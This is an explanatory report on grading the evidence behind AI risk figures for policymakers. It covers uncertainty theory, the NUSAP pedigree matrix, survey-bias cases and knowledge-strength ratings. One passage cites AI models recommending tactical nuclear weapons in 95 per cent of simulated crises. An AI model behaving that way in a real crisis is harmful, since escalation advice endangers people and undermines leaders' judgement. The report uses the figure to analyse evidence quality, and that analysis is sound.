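# Rating the Evidence Behind AI Risk Numbers: Pedigree and Quality Qualifiers in Reports to Policymakers

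## What a risk number leaves out

Governments now receive many kinds of numbers about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), such as experts' probabilities of a catastrophe, modelled estimates of how much harm a system could do, and scores on tests of a system's abilities. Some of these numbers rest on hundreds of recorded cases and others on a handful of educated guesses, but a reader who has only the number cannot tell which. Other fields addressed this problem decades ago with quality qualifiers, which are labels that grade the evidence behind a number or a finding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, prints grades such as "high confidence" beside its conclusions. NUSAP, a notation from the study of environmental policy, accompanies a number with a scored account of how it was produced.

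An invented example shows why a reader might want a risk number to come with a rating of its evidence. A minister receives a briefing with two estimates, each 10 per cent with a range of 5 to 18. The first is the chance that a hospital of a certain size will lose its computers to ransomware next year. The analyst looked up 100 such hospitals, found that ten had suffered this kind of attack in the past year, and calculated the range with the standard formula for a proportion. The second is the chance that someone will use an AI system to kill more than a thousand people within ten years. For this one, an official wrote to twelve experts, reported the median answer, and gave the middle half of the replies as the range.

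The minister has good reasons to treat the two estimates differently. If another analyst drew a fresh sample of 100 hospitals, the result would probably be near 10 per cent again. If another official wrote to twelve other experts, the answer could easily be a small fraction of 1 per cent, or 25 per cent. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a "concerned" group put it at 25 per cent.

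The two estimates also have different implications for spending. Counting 400 hospitals instead of 100 would roughly halve the width of the hospital range but change little else. One good experiment on whether AI systems help people build weapons could cut the attack estimate to a tenth or triple it, so the minister might sensibly pay for the experiment before committing to a policy that is hard to undo. A hospital can also buy insurance, because insurers have enough similar hospitals to set a premium, but they have no comparable pool of AI catastrophes.

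### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is nearly unique. Everyday speech ignores this distinction, and most of what people call "AI risk" would be uncertainty in Knight's terms.

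Knight also made a concession that people who cite him tend to leave out. He wrote that when a person faces only one case, it should not affect their behaviour whether anyone can measure the chances, because the person turns an opinion into odds and acts on the odds. If the minister had to decide once, today, with no chance of learning more, a 10 per cent risk should lead to the same decision whichever estimate it came from. This is a serious objection to rating evidence at all, but governments are seldom in that position. They can commission research, act in stages, reverse their decisions and spread their effort over many dangers, and all of those choices depend on how firm a number is.

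The dominant idea in long-term policy analysis is now deep uncertainty, which is more demanding than Knight's. It is a state in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the outcomes that matter. The definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research organisation RAND. The last part of the original definition concerns how to value the desirability of alternative outcomes, so deep uncertainty can persist among people who agree on every fact. The attack estimate clearly meets the definition, because the twelve experts have no shared model of how an AI system would contribute to a massacre, they disagree about the probabilities, and some of them may think that a thousand deaths is the wrong thing to count.

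Lempert and colleagues therefore warned that a policy planners carefully tune to a best guess may fail when the future differs from what they expected. They recommended policies that do tolerably well across a very large number of plausible futures. To follow that advice, a planner needs to know which numbers are best guesses under deep uncertainty, and cannot tell this from the range around a number.

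### Ignorance and randomness

Even a perfect figure for the hospitals would not let anyone predict which ones criminals will attack next year. Uncertainty that comes from randomness, as this does, is called aleatoric. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

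Lohn separates chance from ignorance with a six-sided die. The player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, and the player also doesn't know what is on the other three faces. The player might reasonably put the probability of a star at 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has one. But the true probability could be as low as 1/6, if no hidden face has a star, or as high as 4/6, if all three do. That range comes entirely from ignorance, so seeing the hidden faces would eliminate it, although the roll would be just as random.

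Real problems mix the two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers learn its statistics from limited records, so their knowledge of that randomness is imperfect. The classification also depends on the analyst. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if not. A coin toss counts as random until somebody measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it will land. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining" and adds a third category for doubt about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables, categories and type of model.

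Epistemic uncertainty does not always shrink as data accumulate, although people often equate it with the part that does. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is in no way random, remains however much data of the kind already in use is collected, and disappears after a single observation of a different kind. For example, a laboratory that runs the same safety test on an AI system a million times will learn very precisely how the system behaves in that test. If the system behaves differently outside the test, the millionth run reveals no more about that than the first did, but one well-documented incident in the outside world could resolve the uncertainty.

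Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe usually comes far more from ignorance than from randomness. An analysis may find that AI models recommend tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. That figure is a respectable measurement of how the models behave in simulation, but experts still do not know how a real crisis would unfold, how closely it would resemble the simulation, or how much its leaders would defer to a machine.

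### The balance of evidence and its weight

In *A Treatise on Probability*, published in 1921, the same year as Knight's book, John Maynard Keynes made a distinction between probability and weight that bears directly on quality qualifiers. He argued that a probability expresses the balance between the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it, while weight is the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight.

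In his example, a player has two urns of black and white balls. The player knows that the first holds equal numbers of each but doesn't know the proportion in the second. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 from either, but the figure for the first urn has more weight. Drawing a white ball from the first urn and putting it back leaves that probability at 1/2. If every proportion in the second urn was equally likely at the start, doing the same there raises the probability of another white to 2/3, and ten whites in a row raise it to 11/12.

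Lohn's notation separates the same two things for AI. It represents an expert's state of mind as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. The implied probability is C/(C + N). An expert with C at 0.25, N at 0.75 and no ignorance has an implied probability of 0.25, and so does an expert with C at 0.001, N at 0.003 and ignorance at 0.996. The fraction corresponds to Keynes's balance, and the sum C + N, which is 1 for the first expert and 0.004 for the second, stands in for his weight. Lohn admits that asking experts for such figures is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable".

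Thin evidence for a danger does not mean the danger is small. Keynes held that the weight of the argument for a claim equals the weight of the argument for its opposite, so thin evidence for catastrophe is equally thin evidence for safety. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that he repeated the point in a footnote to his *General Theory*, which warns that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable". Confusing the two is the more dangerous of two misreadings of weight for policy. The other is that a probability with more weight is more likely to be correct. On Keynes's theory, a probability states what given evidence supports, and it can do so accurately however much or little evidence there is.

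Keynes invented the concept of weight but wondered whether it had "much practical significance", and he found it hard to think of a clear example where it should affect a decision. The urns are such an example. Suppose a player wins £60 for correctly guessing the colour of the next ball, and can buy one trial draw beforehand. The trial draw is worthless with the known urn, but with the unknown urn it raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, so it is worth £10. Two bets with the same odds can therefore justify different spending on information, and so can the minister's two estimates.

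Keynes also thought that people can compare the weight of two arguments only in special cases, chiefly where one body of evidence contains all of the other and something more. This doubt is harder to answer. A scale from "low" to "high" assumes far more, because raters must place a field trial, a computer model and a panel of experts on one line.

### What an interval covers

The width of a range is not a reliable guide to the strength of the evidence, though many readers assume that a narrow range means strong evidence. This report uses "spread" for the range of values that a method produces. Keynes considered the idea using "probable error", the distance from the best estimate within which the true value is as likely as not to fall. He granted that this error usually shrinks as evidence grows. But suppose a quantity could be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with 5 the likeliest, and new evidence rules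 out 6 and 7. The investigator now knows more, but the probable error may well have grown.

The opposite case, a narrow range around a badly wrong number, does more harm. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions if its assumptions hold. In a survey, the main assumption is that respondents differ from everyone else only by chance, or in ways the analysts have corrected for. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when this assumption fails by comparing three surveys of first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among American adults with the official count of doses given.

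| Survey | Responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 percentage points |

With 250,000 responses, the usual margin of error is about a quarter of a percentage point either way, so the Delphi-Facebook estimate, which was off by 17 points, missed by about seventy times its margin. The small Axios-Ipsos survey had the widest intervals, and they contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The official count may also contain errors, but Bradley and colleagues tested the effect of errors of 5 or 10 per cent, which are too small to explain a 17-point gap.

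The error of a survey average equals ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ, where N is the population, n the number of responses, σ the variation in the population, and ρ the correlation between being vaccinated and ending up in the survey. The United States has roughly 255 million adults, so with 250,000 responses the square root is about 32. Since σ is about 0.5, a correlation of just 0.01 produces an error of about 16 percentage points. The confidence interval leaves out ρ. Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April 2021, the survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave a less accurate estimate than a random sample of ten people would have. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents estimated vaccination less accurately than one with 2,700.

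The Delphi-Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users and did not correct for education, which left people without a college degree underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. A reader who knew this could have given its estimate a lower confidence rating on the day it came out, without waiting for the official count. A confidence rating is a verbal grade of how well a finding is supported, not a probability or a confidence interval. The survey's organisers had asked readers to treat its point estimates with caution, but then reported point estimates of vaccine uptake in their own publications. This suggests that a caveat in the documentation is easily lost when the number is reported.

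AI researchers often omit even the interval. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that 75 per cent of the results had no estimate of variability. They want evaluators to report variability and also state the strength of knowledge, which is risk analysts' term for the quality of the background knowledge behind a stated probability. They add that weak knowledge doesn't reflect badly on the analyst, since even a careful assessment will be rated weak when there is little data on the subject.

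### Three kinds of AI number

An expert probability is the chance that a specialist or forecaster gives to an event such as human extinction through AI. These figures are sometimes collected through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting them. A modelled estimate comes from a calculation that breaks a harm into steps, puts a number on each and combines the numbers. A capability measurement is a score from a capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do. People use these scores as evidence about the harm the system could cause or enable.

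An expert probability, a modelled estimate or a test score can come with a range, but the range covers only part of the uncertainty. For an expert probability, it usually shows how much the panel disagreed, not errors they all share. For a modelled estimate, it shows how the result changes when the inputs vary and the list of steps stays fixed. For a test score, it shows the effect of chance in the questions and attempts, but not whether success on the test is related to harm outside it. There is no official count of AI catastrophes to check these numbers against, as there was for vaccinations when Bradley and colleagues did their study.

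One response is to discard the weakest numbers. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that policymakers should do this with extinction forecasts. Lohn would keep the probability and have policymakers also ask how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is. Discarding a number has a drawback when officials face what AI assessment reports call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Keeping the number and grading it avoids that drawback, if the grading works.

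The test of an evidence-quality rating is whether policymakers can learn something true and useful from it that they could not learn from the number and its range. The rating is unreliable if competent raters grade the same evidence differently, or if highly rated numbers turn out wrong as often as poorly rated ones. It is not useful if readers ignore it, misread it, or would have made the same decision without it.

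## The NUSAP notation and the pedigree matrix

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, invented NUSAP, a notation that puts information about quality next to a number, where people already put the unit. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), they blamed the neglect of uncertainty and quality partly on a prejudice that mathematical language is "inherently precise".

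Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, were particularly worried about computer models. They complained that a model's inputs may be guesses collected from experts, that its equations may come from a standard software package, and that the only check may be a comparison with other models that nobody can test either. The model still produces a number, which officials may take for a scientific prediction.

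Scientists who know about such weaknesses have trouble communicating them. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) describes an adviser who tells officials that the chance of a serious accident is one in a million. Officials will not be able to follow the statement if the adviser explains every source of doubt in prose, but leaving the doubts out lets critics say that the adviser claimed more certainty than the facts allowed. A compact notation offers a way to convey the doubts while keeping the statement easy to follow.

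The same article compares a scientist to a marksman whose rifle has a faulty sight. The shots may land close together but far from the bullseye. On a shooting range anyone can see the miss, but in most research nobody can see the target, so readers have to learn about the rifle to judge whether the shots are in the right place. In NUSAP, the spread shows how tightly the shots cluster and the pedigree describes the rifle.

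### The five heads

NUSAP stands for Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree. Costanza and colleagues demonstrate the notation on a 1980s forecast by the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, that the Earth's average temperature would rise by between 1.6 and 4.5 °C over the next 40 years. In NUSAP notation, the forecast becomes 3 °C ±50% [0.5] {2, 2, 2}.

| Head | Entry | Meaning |
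|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 3 | Best single value |
| Unit | °C | Rise in average temperature over 40 years |
| Spread | ±50% | 1.5 to 4.5 °C, close to the original range |
| Assessment | 0.5 | Reliability of the figure, from 0 to 1 |
| Pedigree | 2, 2, 2 | Scores out of 4 for theory, data and acceptance by other scientists |

The numeral is 3 rather than 3.05, the midpoint of the original range, because the extra digits would imply a precision that the forecast did not have. A numeral can also be a loose expression. PBL's *Goals and use*, a page in the Dutch environmental assessment agency's catalogue of methods for handling uncertainty, gives the example of "a million", which does not mean a number between 999,999 and 1,000,001. The unit can include extra information such as a date, which matters for sums of money.

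Assessment is a judgement of how far to trust the number as a whole. Analysts can express it as a word, such as "optimistic", or as an estimate of systematic error, which pushes every measurement in the same direction. Costanza and colleagues use the average of the pedigree scores, scaled from 0 to 1.

The three pedigree scores for the warming forecast came from a matrix that Costanza and colleagues designed for numerical estimates in general. Theory got 2 because researchers had computational models but no effective theory. Data got 2 because most of the inputs were calculations based indirectly on measurements. Acceptance got 2, the score for a field with competing schools. The total is 6 out of 12, or 0.5. Costanza and colleagues concluded that knowledge of the problem was "too weak and unfocused" for effective decisions.

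Funtowicz and Ravetz connect the last three categories to different levels of uncertainty. Spread covers inexactness, which standard statistics can handle. Assessment covers unreliability, which requires professional judgement. Pedigree covers what they call the "border with ignorance", as when modellers realise they may have left out something that would invalidate the whole exercise.

### The standard matrix

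A pedigree matrix is a table with a column for each criterion and a row describing each score. Analysts use different matrices for different kinds of information. The standard one for model inputs has four criteria. PBL gives a version that researchers designed for emissions data, shown below in slightly simplified wording.

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Methodological rigour | Validation |
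|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the quantity wanted | Controlled experiments, large samples and direct measurements | Best available practice in an established discipline | Comparison with independent measurements of the same variable over a long span |
| 3 | Good fit | Field or historical data, small samples and direct measurements | Reliable method, common in an established discipline, or best practice in an immature one | Comparison with independent measurements of a closely related variable over a shorter period |
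| 2 | Good correlation with the quantity wanted, but a measure of something else | Modelled data or indirect measurements | Acceptable method, with limited agreement on its reliability | Comparison with measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weak correlation | Educated guesses and rules of thumb | Preliminary method of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect check |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | No check |

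Suppose an official wants to know how many people in a town drive after drinking, and uses the number of drink-driving convictions. Convictions go up when the police stop more cars, so the proxy score might be only 1. The empirical basis might score 4, because courts count their convictions directly. Methodological rigour depends on how carefully the courts keep their records. Validation scores 0 if nobody has compared the figure with other evidence, such as breath tests of randomly chosen drivers. The columns are independent, so a number can score high on one and low on another.

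### From four scores to one

Solvents in paint give off vapours called volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which the Dutch government wants to reduce. To estimate the yearly total, analysts combine paint sales in five sectors with import statistics and some assumptions, such as how much VOC imported paint contains and how much thinner painters add. In a set of case studies, van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, interviewed experts about these inputs. Each interview began with a warning about the biases that affect expert judgement, such as overconfidence. The expert then talked through the strengths and weaknesses of each input and scored it one criterion at a time. These are the scores for five of the twelve inputs they list:

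| Input | Proxy | Empirical | Method | Validation | Average (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of ship paint | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sales of do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Quantity of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Thinner use in do-it-yourself painting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| VOC content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The average is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum. For ship paint, the scores add up to 10.5 out of 16, which gives 0.66, or 0.7 after rounding. Van der Sluijs and colleagues call this figure "strength", and Costanza and colleagues call theirs a "grade".

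Averaging hides that nobody had validated the sales figure for ship paint. Its average is nearly as high as the one for do-it-yourself paint, which did have an independent check. Similarly, an input scored 4, 4, 4 and 0 has the same average, 0.75, as an input scored 3 on everything, but an analyst should respond to them differently. The input with the 0 urgently needs a check against outside data, and may turn out to be excellent or badly wrong. The other has already had a reasonable check and has no glaring weakness.

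One alternative is to use the lowest score. When a calculation multiplies two numbers of different quality, Costanza and colleagues similarly give the product the lower of the two average scores. Applied to the four criteria, though, this rule would be too coarse to be useful. Eight of the twelve paint inputs scored 0 for validation, so ship paint sales, which come from national statistics, would rate no higher than a guess about thinner.

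When a calculation adds numbers together, Costanza and colleagues average their scores, giving larger numbers more weight. They also raise the score when two independent methods give nearly the same answer, but their own example shows how this can go wrong. They estimated the yearly value of an acre of wetland in Louisiana by adding up its benefits, such as shrimp, recreation and storm protection, which came to about $170. They then added $500 for the value people place on having the wetland available in future, or simply on its existence. This was a rough figure drawn from studies of other areas, with pedigree scores of 1, 0 and 1. The total of about $700 matched a separate estimate based on the solar energy that the wetland captures, so they gave the combined estimate a score of 0.6, although the two estimates had scored only 0.3 and 0.5 separately. Without the $500, which was the worst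 number in the calculation, the two methods would have given $170 and $700, and there would have been no agreement to justify raising the score.

### The diagnostic diagram

Van der Sluijs and colleagues plot each input on a diagnostic diagram to find those that are both influential and poorly supported. The vertical axis shows how much an input contributes to the uncertainty in the result, and the horizontal axis shows its average pedigree score, with strong inputs on the left and weak ones on the right. The dangerous inputs are in the top right corner, since a weak input does little harm if it barely affects the result, and an influential one may not be a problem if the knowledge behind it is good.

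The researchers asked the experts for a probability distribution for each input to the paint estimate. They then used Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those distributions. In 95 per cent of the runs, the total for 1998 was within about 15 per cent of the average of 52,000 tonnes. The researchers could then work out how much of this variation came from each input.

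The most problematic input was the assumed VOC content of imported paint. Other important ones were the amount of thinner used in industry, the overlap between import statistics and national sales statistics, and imports too small to appear in the statistics. Testing some tins of imported paint would be an obvious next step, but an official who saw only "52,000 tonnes, ±15 per cent" could not know that.

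PBL explains the top left corner of the diagram, where inputs are influential and well supported, by distinguishing randomness from ignorance. If an input has a wide spread and a strong pedigree, the uncertainty comes from the system under study and not from poor knowledge of it, so more research would do little to narrow the range. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it relies on the pedigree score to decide which uncertainties are worth paying to reduce. If the experts overrate the evidence for an input, funders who follow the diagram will direct money away from it.

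The influence measure also has a weakness, because it comes from the model. Van der Sluijs and colleagues warn that if the theory and data behind an input are poor, the model may represent it badly, and a better model might show that it matters more. An input with a low pedigree score may therefore look harmless on the diagram because it is poorly understood.

### Larger models and their assumptions

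PBL's *Strengths and limitations* says NUSAP can be applied only to simple calculations with few inputs, though it adds that complicated calculations may be beyond any method of uncertainty analysis. Van der Sluijs and colleagues disagree, and tested the method on TIMER, an energy model with about 300 variables that was used to produce emission scenarios for the IPCC. Because scoring every variable would have been impractical, the team first varied them between half and one and a half times their normal values to see which ones changed the projected carbon dioxide emissions. They kept the sensitive ones, added some that a modeller considered uncertain, and grouped the resulting 39 inputs onto 18 scoring cards.

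Nineteen experts in energy and uncertainty analysis then split into three groups at a workshop. They discussed each card with a moderator, and then each expert scored it individually. The matrix had a fifth criterion, theoretical understanding, because theory about how energy systems change is still at an early stage. The experts also recorded whether an estimate was "value-laden", meaning that preferences, optimism or political considerations could have influenced it.

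Three inputs came close to the danger zone: the population scenario, structural change (how the make-up of an economy shifts as it develops), and the rate at which energy efficiency improves without any push from prices. All three had a large effect on the projected emissions, and the experts rated their pedigree as weak to moderate.

To show disagreement among the experts, the researchers plotted each group's scores on kite diagrams instead of averaging them. A kite diagram has one axis for each criterion, running from 0 at the centre to 4 at the corner. The area up to the lowest score that any expert gave is green, the band from there to the highest score is amber, and the rest is red. A wide amber band means that the experts disagreed. When a single low score greatly shrank the green area, the researchers added a lighter green area to show the result without that outlier. On the diagnostic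 diagram, they showed disagreement as error bars around each input.

These exercises scored the numbers that go into a model, and PBL's *Sorts and locations of uncertainty addressed* notes that most pedigree work has concentrated on such inputs. But a model with excellent inputs can still rest on a bad assumption, such as the choice of which processes to include. Van der Sluijs and colleagues therefore tried the method on assumptions as well, for two indicators in a Dutch environmental report that feeds into national policy. Each indicator came from a chain of models in which one model's output became another's input.

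The experts scored assumptions from 0 to 2 on different criteria, including how plausible the assumption was, whether other experts or stakeholders would have made the same one, how many alternatives were available, and whether the analysts had chosen it because they were short of time or money. They also estimated how much each assumption affected the result, because testing this properly would often have meant building a new model.

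The researchers and a workshop of experts listed 23 assumptions about the change in the length of the growing season and reviewed the seven that seemed most important. The choice of climate model was among the weakest. They listed 24 assumptions about deaths and hospital admissions caused by ozone and reviewed 14. One of the weakest was that all the uncertainty in the indicator came from the relative risk, which compares how often people fall ill with and without exposure. Any range calculated on that assumption would leave out every other source of error.

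### How far scorers agree

A pedigree score is of little use if it depends mainly on who gave it. Weidema (1998), in *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory*, tested whether different people give similar scores, using a related matrix for life-cycle assessment, which studies the environmental effects of a product from raw materials to disposal. Seven people scored the same ten data sets. Most scores matched, and those that differed were usually one step apart on the scale. Fewer than 10 per cent of scores differed in a way that affected the overall assessment of a data set. Scoring took less than ten minutes per data set.

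This is encouraging, but Weidema's matrix covers matters such as the age and source of the data, which a scorer can often look up. Deciding whether a method is "acceptable" or "reliable" leaves much more room for opinion. Wording also affects how well scorers agree, and Weidema rewrote parts of the matrix after studying why people had given different scores.

Belgian researchers met the same problem when they modelled how many people catch Salmonella from minced pork. Boone's doctoral thesis on the project describes a trial in which ten partners scored 12 inputs. Afterwards the team had to clarify several definitions, especially those of proxy and empirical basis. For example, they added to the matrix that data from another region should lower the proxy score. A panel of 12 experts then scored all 101 candidate inputs. Boone, Van der Stede and colleagues (2009) report in *NUSAP Method for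 Evaluating the Data Quality* that validation scores were significantly lower than the others, and that the exercise helped the team choose 20 inputs for the model.

*Methodology for the evaluation of the quality of data*, a conference poster by Boone, Van der Stede and colleagues, points out that the low validation scores could mean either that nobody had validated the inputs or that the experts did not know whether anybody had. Only the first explanation is about the number itself. Boone's matrix has separate codes for scorers who lack information or expertise, which should help tell the two cases apart if scorers use them.

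Boone's formula for combining the experts' scores gives more weight to experts who rate their own expertise highly. In an earlier chapter, though, Boone asked 11 Salmonella experts from an international conference questions with known answers, and found that their self-ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Weighting the experts by self-rating gave worse results than weighting them equally.

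The formula also lowers the score for a criterion when experts disagree. If six experts give 4 and six give 0, the result is 0, lower than if all twelve had given 1. A reader of the final figure cannot tell whether the experts agreed that the evidence was very weak or disagreed about it. Kite diagrams distinguish these two cases.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Pedigree scores are ordinal, meaning they rank descriptions without measuring how far apart they are. A 4 for empirical basis is better than a 3, but nothing shows that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 0 to 1. Averaging the scores assumes that the steps are equal and that a point gained on one criterion makes up for a point lost on another.

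These assumptions can determine which of two inputs scores higher. Suppose one input scores 4, 4, 1 and 0, and another scores 2, 2, 3 and 3. The totals are 9 and 10 out of 16, so the second input looks better. But if direct measurement of exactly the right quantity is far more valuable than anything below it, the top row should count as 6 instead of 4. The rows keep the same order, but the totals become 13 and 10 out of 24, and the first input looks better. The matrix gives no reason to prefer either scale. The problem is worse for analysts who convert scores into wider ranges, because they rely on the exact distances between scores.

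Labels for the averages are just as arbitrary. The Belgian poster calls anything above 0.4 "high strength". On a scale like that, an input would average 0.5 and rank as high if experts with full confidence in their expertise all gave it a 2 on every criterion. Yet Costanza and colleagues also gave the warming forecast a row of 2s, for a score of 0.5, and judged the knowledge behind it too weak for effective decisions.

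The wording of the rows can also lead to high scores for poor evidence. The standard matrix gives its highest score for empirical basis to large samples, so the huge but badly wrong Delphi-Facebook vaccination survey would score well on that criterion. A careful scorer could mark it down under proxy or methodological rigour, but its size would still raise its average.

Costanza and colleagues, who invented the method, anticipated some of this. They call the average a "suggestive index", not a measured quantity, and warn against using it in elaborate calculations. They also admit that some of their rules are arbitrary in detail and say users can change them. But the same article gives rules for carrying the average through sums, differences and products, and a table of the results looks much like a table of measurements.

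### The discussion and the score

Advocates of NUSAP reply that the discussion matters more than the score. Van der Sluijs and colleagues call the moderated discussion an essential part of their method for scoring assumptions, because experts who argue for high or low scores correct each other's blind spots. They chose not to ask for a consensus, since they regard disagreement among experts as part of the uncertainty. The matrix gives the experts an agenda, so they have to discuss validation even if they would rather talk about the model.

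The paint study supports this reply. Besides producing scores, the interviews identified five disputable assumptions, 15 sources of error and four possible sources of motivational bias (reasons someone might prefer a higher or lower figure). A list of these would be far more useful to an official than an average of 0.3. The modellers also learned which input to improve, and that advice would have been the same whether the input scored 0.3 or 0.4.

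The reply is less convincing when the reader was not at the meeting. A minister who receives a briefing sees the score but not the argument behind it, which was supposed to be the valuable part. It would help to print the four scores separately, with a sentence explaining the lowest, such as "Nobody has checked this figure against independent data." That is short enough for a briefing, and the reader can understand it without knowing what 0.7 means.

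Even then, agreement among scorers would not show that the scores are right. The paint, energy and Salmonella studies compared inputs with one another rather than with later, better measurements, so they cannot show whether numbers with a poor pedigree are wrong more often.

According to PBL, pedigree scores can come from one analyst's rough estimate or from a group of experts who debate every input and combine the scores with a full Monte Carlo analysis. PBL also says the method has no settled guidelines for good practice and no quality assurance system. A pedigree of 2, 2, 2 looks the same whether it took one person five minutes or nineteen experts a workshop. Funtowicz and Ravetz set out to solve this problem for numbers in general. Anyone who prints a pedigree score should also state who gave it and how.

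## Four ways to join a quality rating to a probability

Most pedigree scores describe quantities, such as the tonnes of vapour that paint gives off in a year. A probability is harder to rate because it already expresses uncertainty, and readers can confuse it with the rating. An analyst can print the rating beside the probability, use the rating to widen a range, give several ranges with different levels of confidence, or report separate figures for the evidence on each side. The minister's 10 per cent estimate for an AI-enabled attack, which an official collected from twelve experts, is a good test of each method.

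### A rating beside the probability

The simplest option comes from Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, and several colleagues. In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, Flage and Aven start from the idea that a probability expresses an analyst's uncertainty given some background knowledge. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how uncertain the probability itself is. But the background knowledge can be poor, so they grade it on four points.

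| Point | Strong knowledge (all four must hold) | Weak knowledge (any one is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomena and models | Well understood, with models known to be accurate enough | Poorly understood, with no models or models that predict badly |
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broad agreement | Little agreement |

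Anything in between is moderate, for example when people understand a process well but have only a crude model of it. The attack estimate is weak on at least three of the four points, so the briefing would read "10 per cent, weak knowledge".

Flage and Aven also ask how much a doubtful assumption matters. In their example, an analyst estimates the chance that leaking gas will ignite on an offshore platform, using a crude model of how the gas spreads. If a small change in the assumed spread would push the risk past the company's limit, the analyst should mention the gas model whenever the probability comes up. If only an unrealistically large change would do that, the model's crudeness matters little.

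Wilson and colleagues applied the scheme to an AI system, reanalysing tests in which a language model ranked equally qualified job candidates whose names suggested Black or white men. They counted a ranking as discriminatory if it selected one group at less than 80 per cent of the other's rate. This happened in 55 per cent of cases (confidence interval 54 to 57 per cent). With another common threshold, two-thirds, the share fell to 21 per cent. This reasonable change in the definition of harm moved the result by more than 30 points, although the confidence interval was less than three points wide. Wilson and colleagues rated the knowledge as weak, partly because the tests left out human review of the rankings. The rating is a useful warning, but a sentence saying how much the result depends on the threshold would be a better one.

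*Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2017) showed that two competent people could apply the original criteria to the same evidence and get different grades. Suppose the assumptions are reasonable and the experts agree, but there are no data and the models predict badly. One assessor can call the knowledge weak because one weak point is enough, while another can call it moderate because the evidence seems to fall between the criteria for weak and strong. Flage and Aven responded with a clearer version, in which the assessor grades each of the four points separately and uses the worst grade as the overall grade.

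This makes "strong" very rare. Four points with three grades each give 81 combinations, of which one is strong, 15 are moderate and 65 are weak. (Goerlandt and Reniers give 16 moderate and 64 weak, a small slip that doesn't affect their argument.) Under this rule, extra evidence can also lower the grade. An analyst with strong data, reasonable assumptions and experts who agree, but no model, gets a "strong", because the scheme skips points that are not relevant. If the analyst then adds a crude model, the grade drops to "weak". Keynes's weight can only increase when relevant evidence arrives, so the grade does not measure weight.

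A more serious problem is that some analysts use the grade to change the risk category. Goerlandt and Reniers quote work by Aven and others in which a risk moves up a category, from low to medium or from medium to high, if the knowledge behind it is moderate or weak. Under the new rule, 80 of the 81 combinations would trigger this upgrade. A medium risk with weak evidence would then look the same as a high risk with strong evidence, although the minister might want to commission research on the first and act immediately on the second. The upgrade also treats weak evidence as a sign of danger, although it is no more a sign of danger than of safety. The report card by Wilson and colleagues has a similar problem, since it sums up "moderate harm and high uncertainty" as "very high risk".

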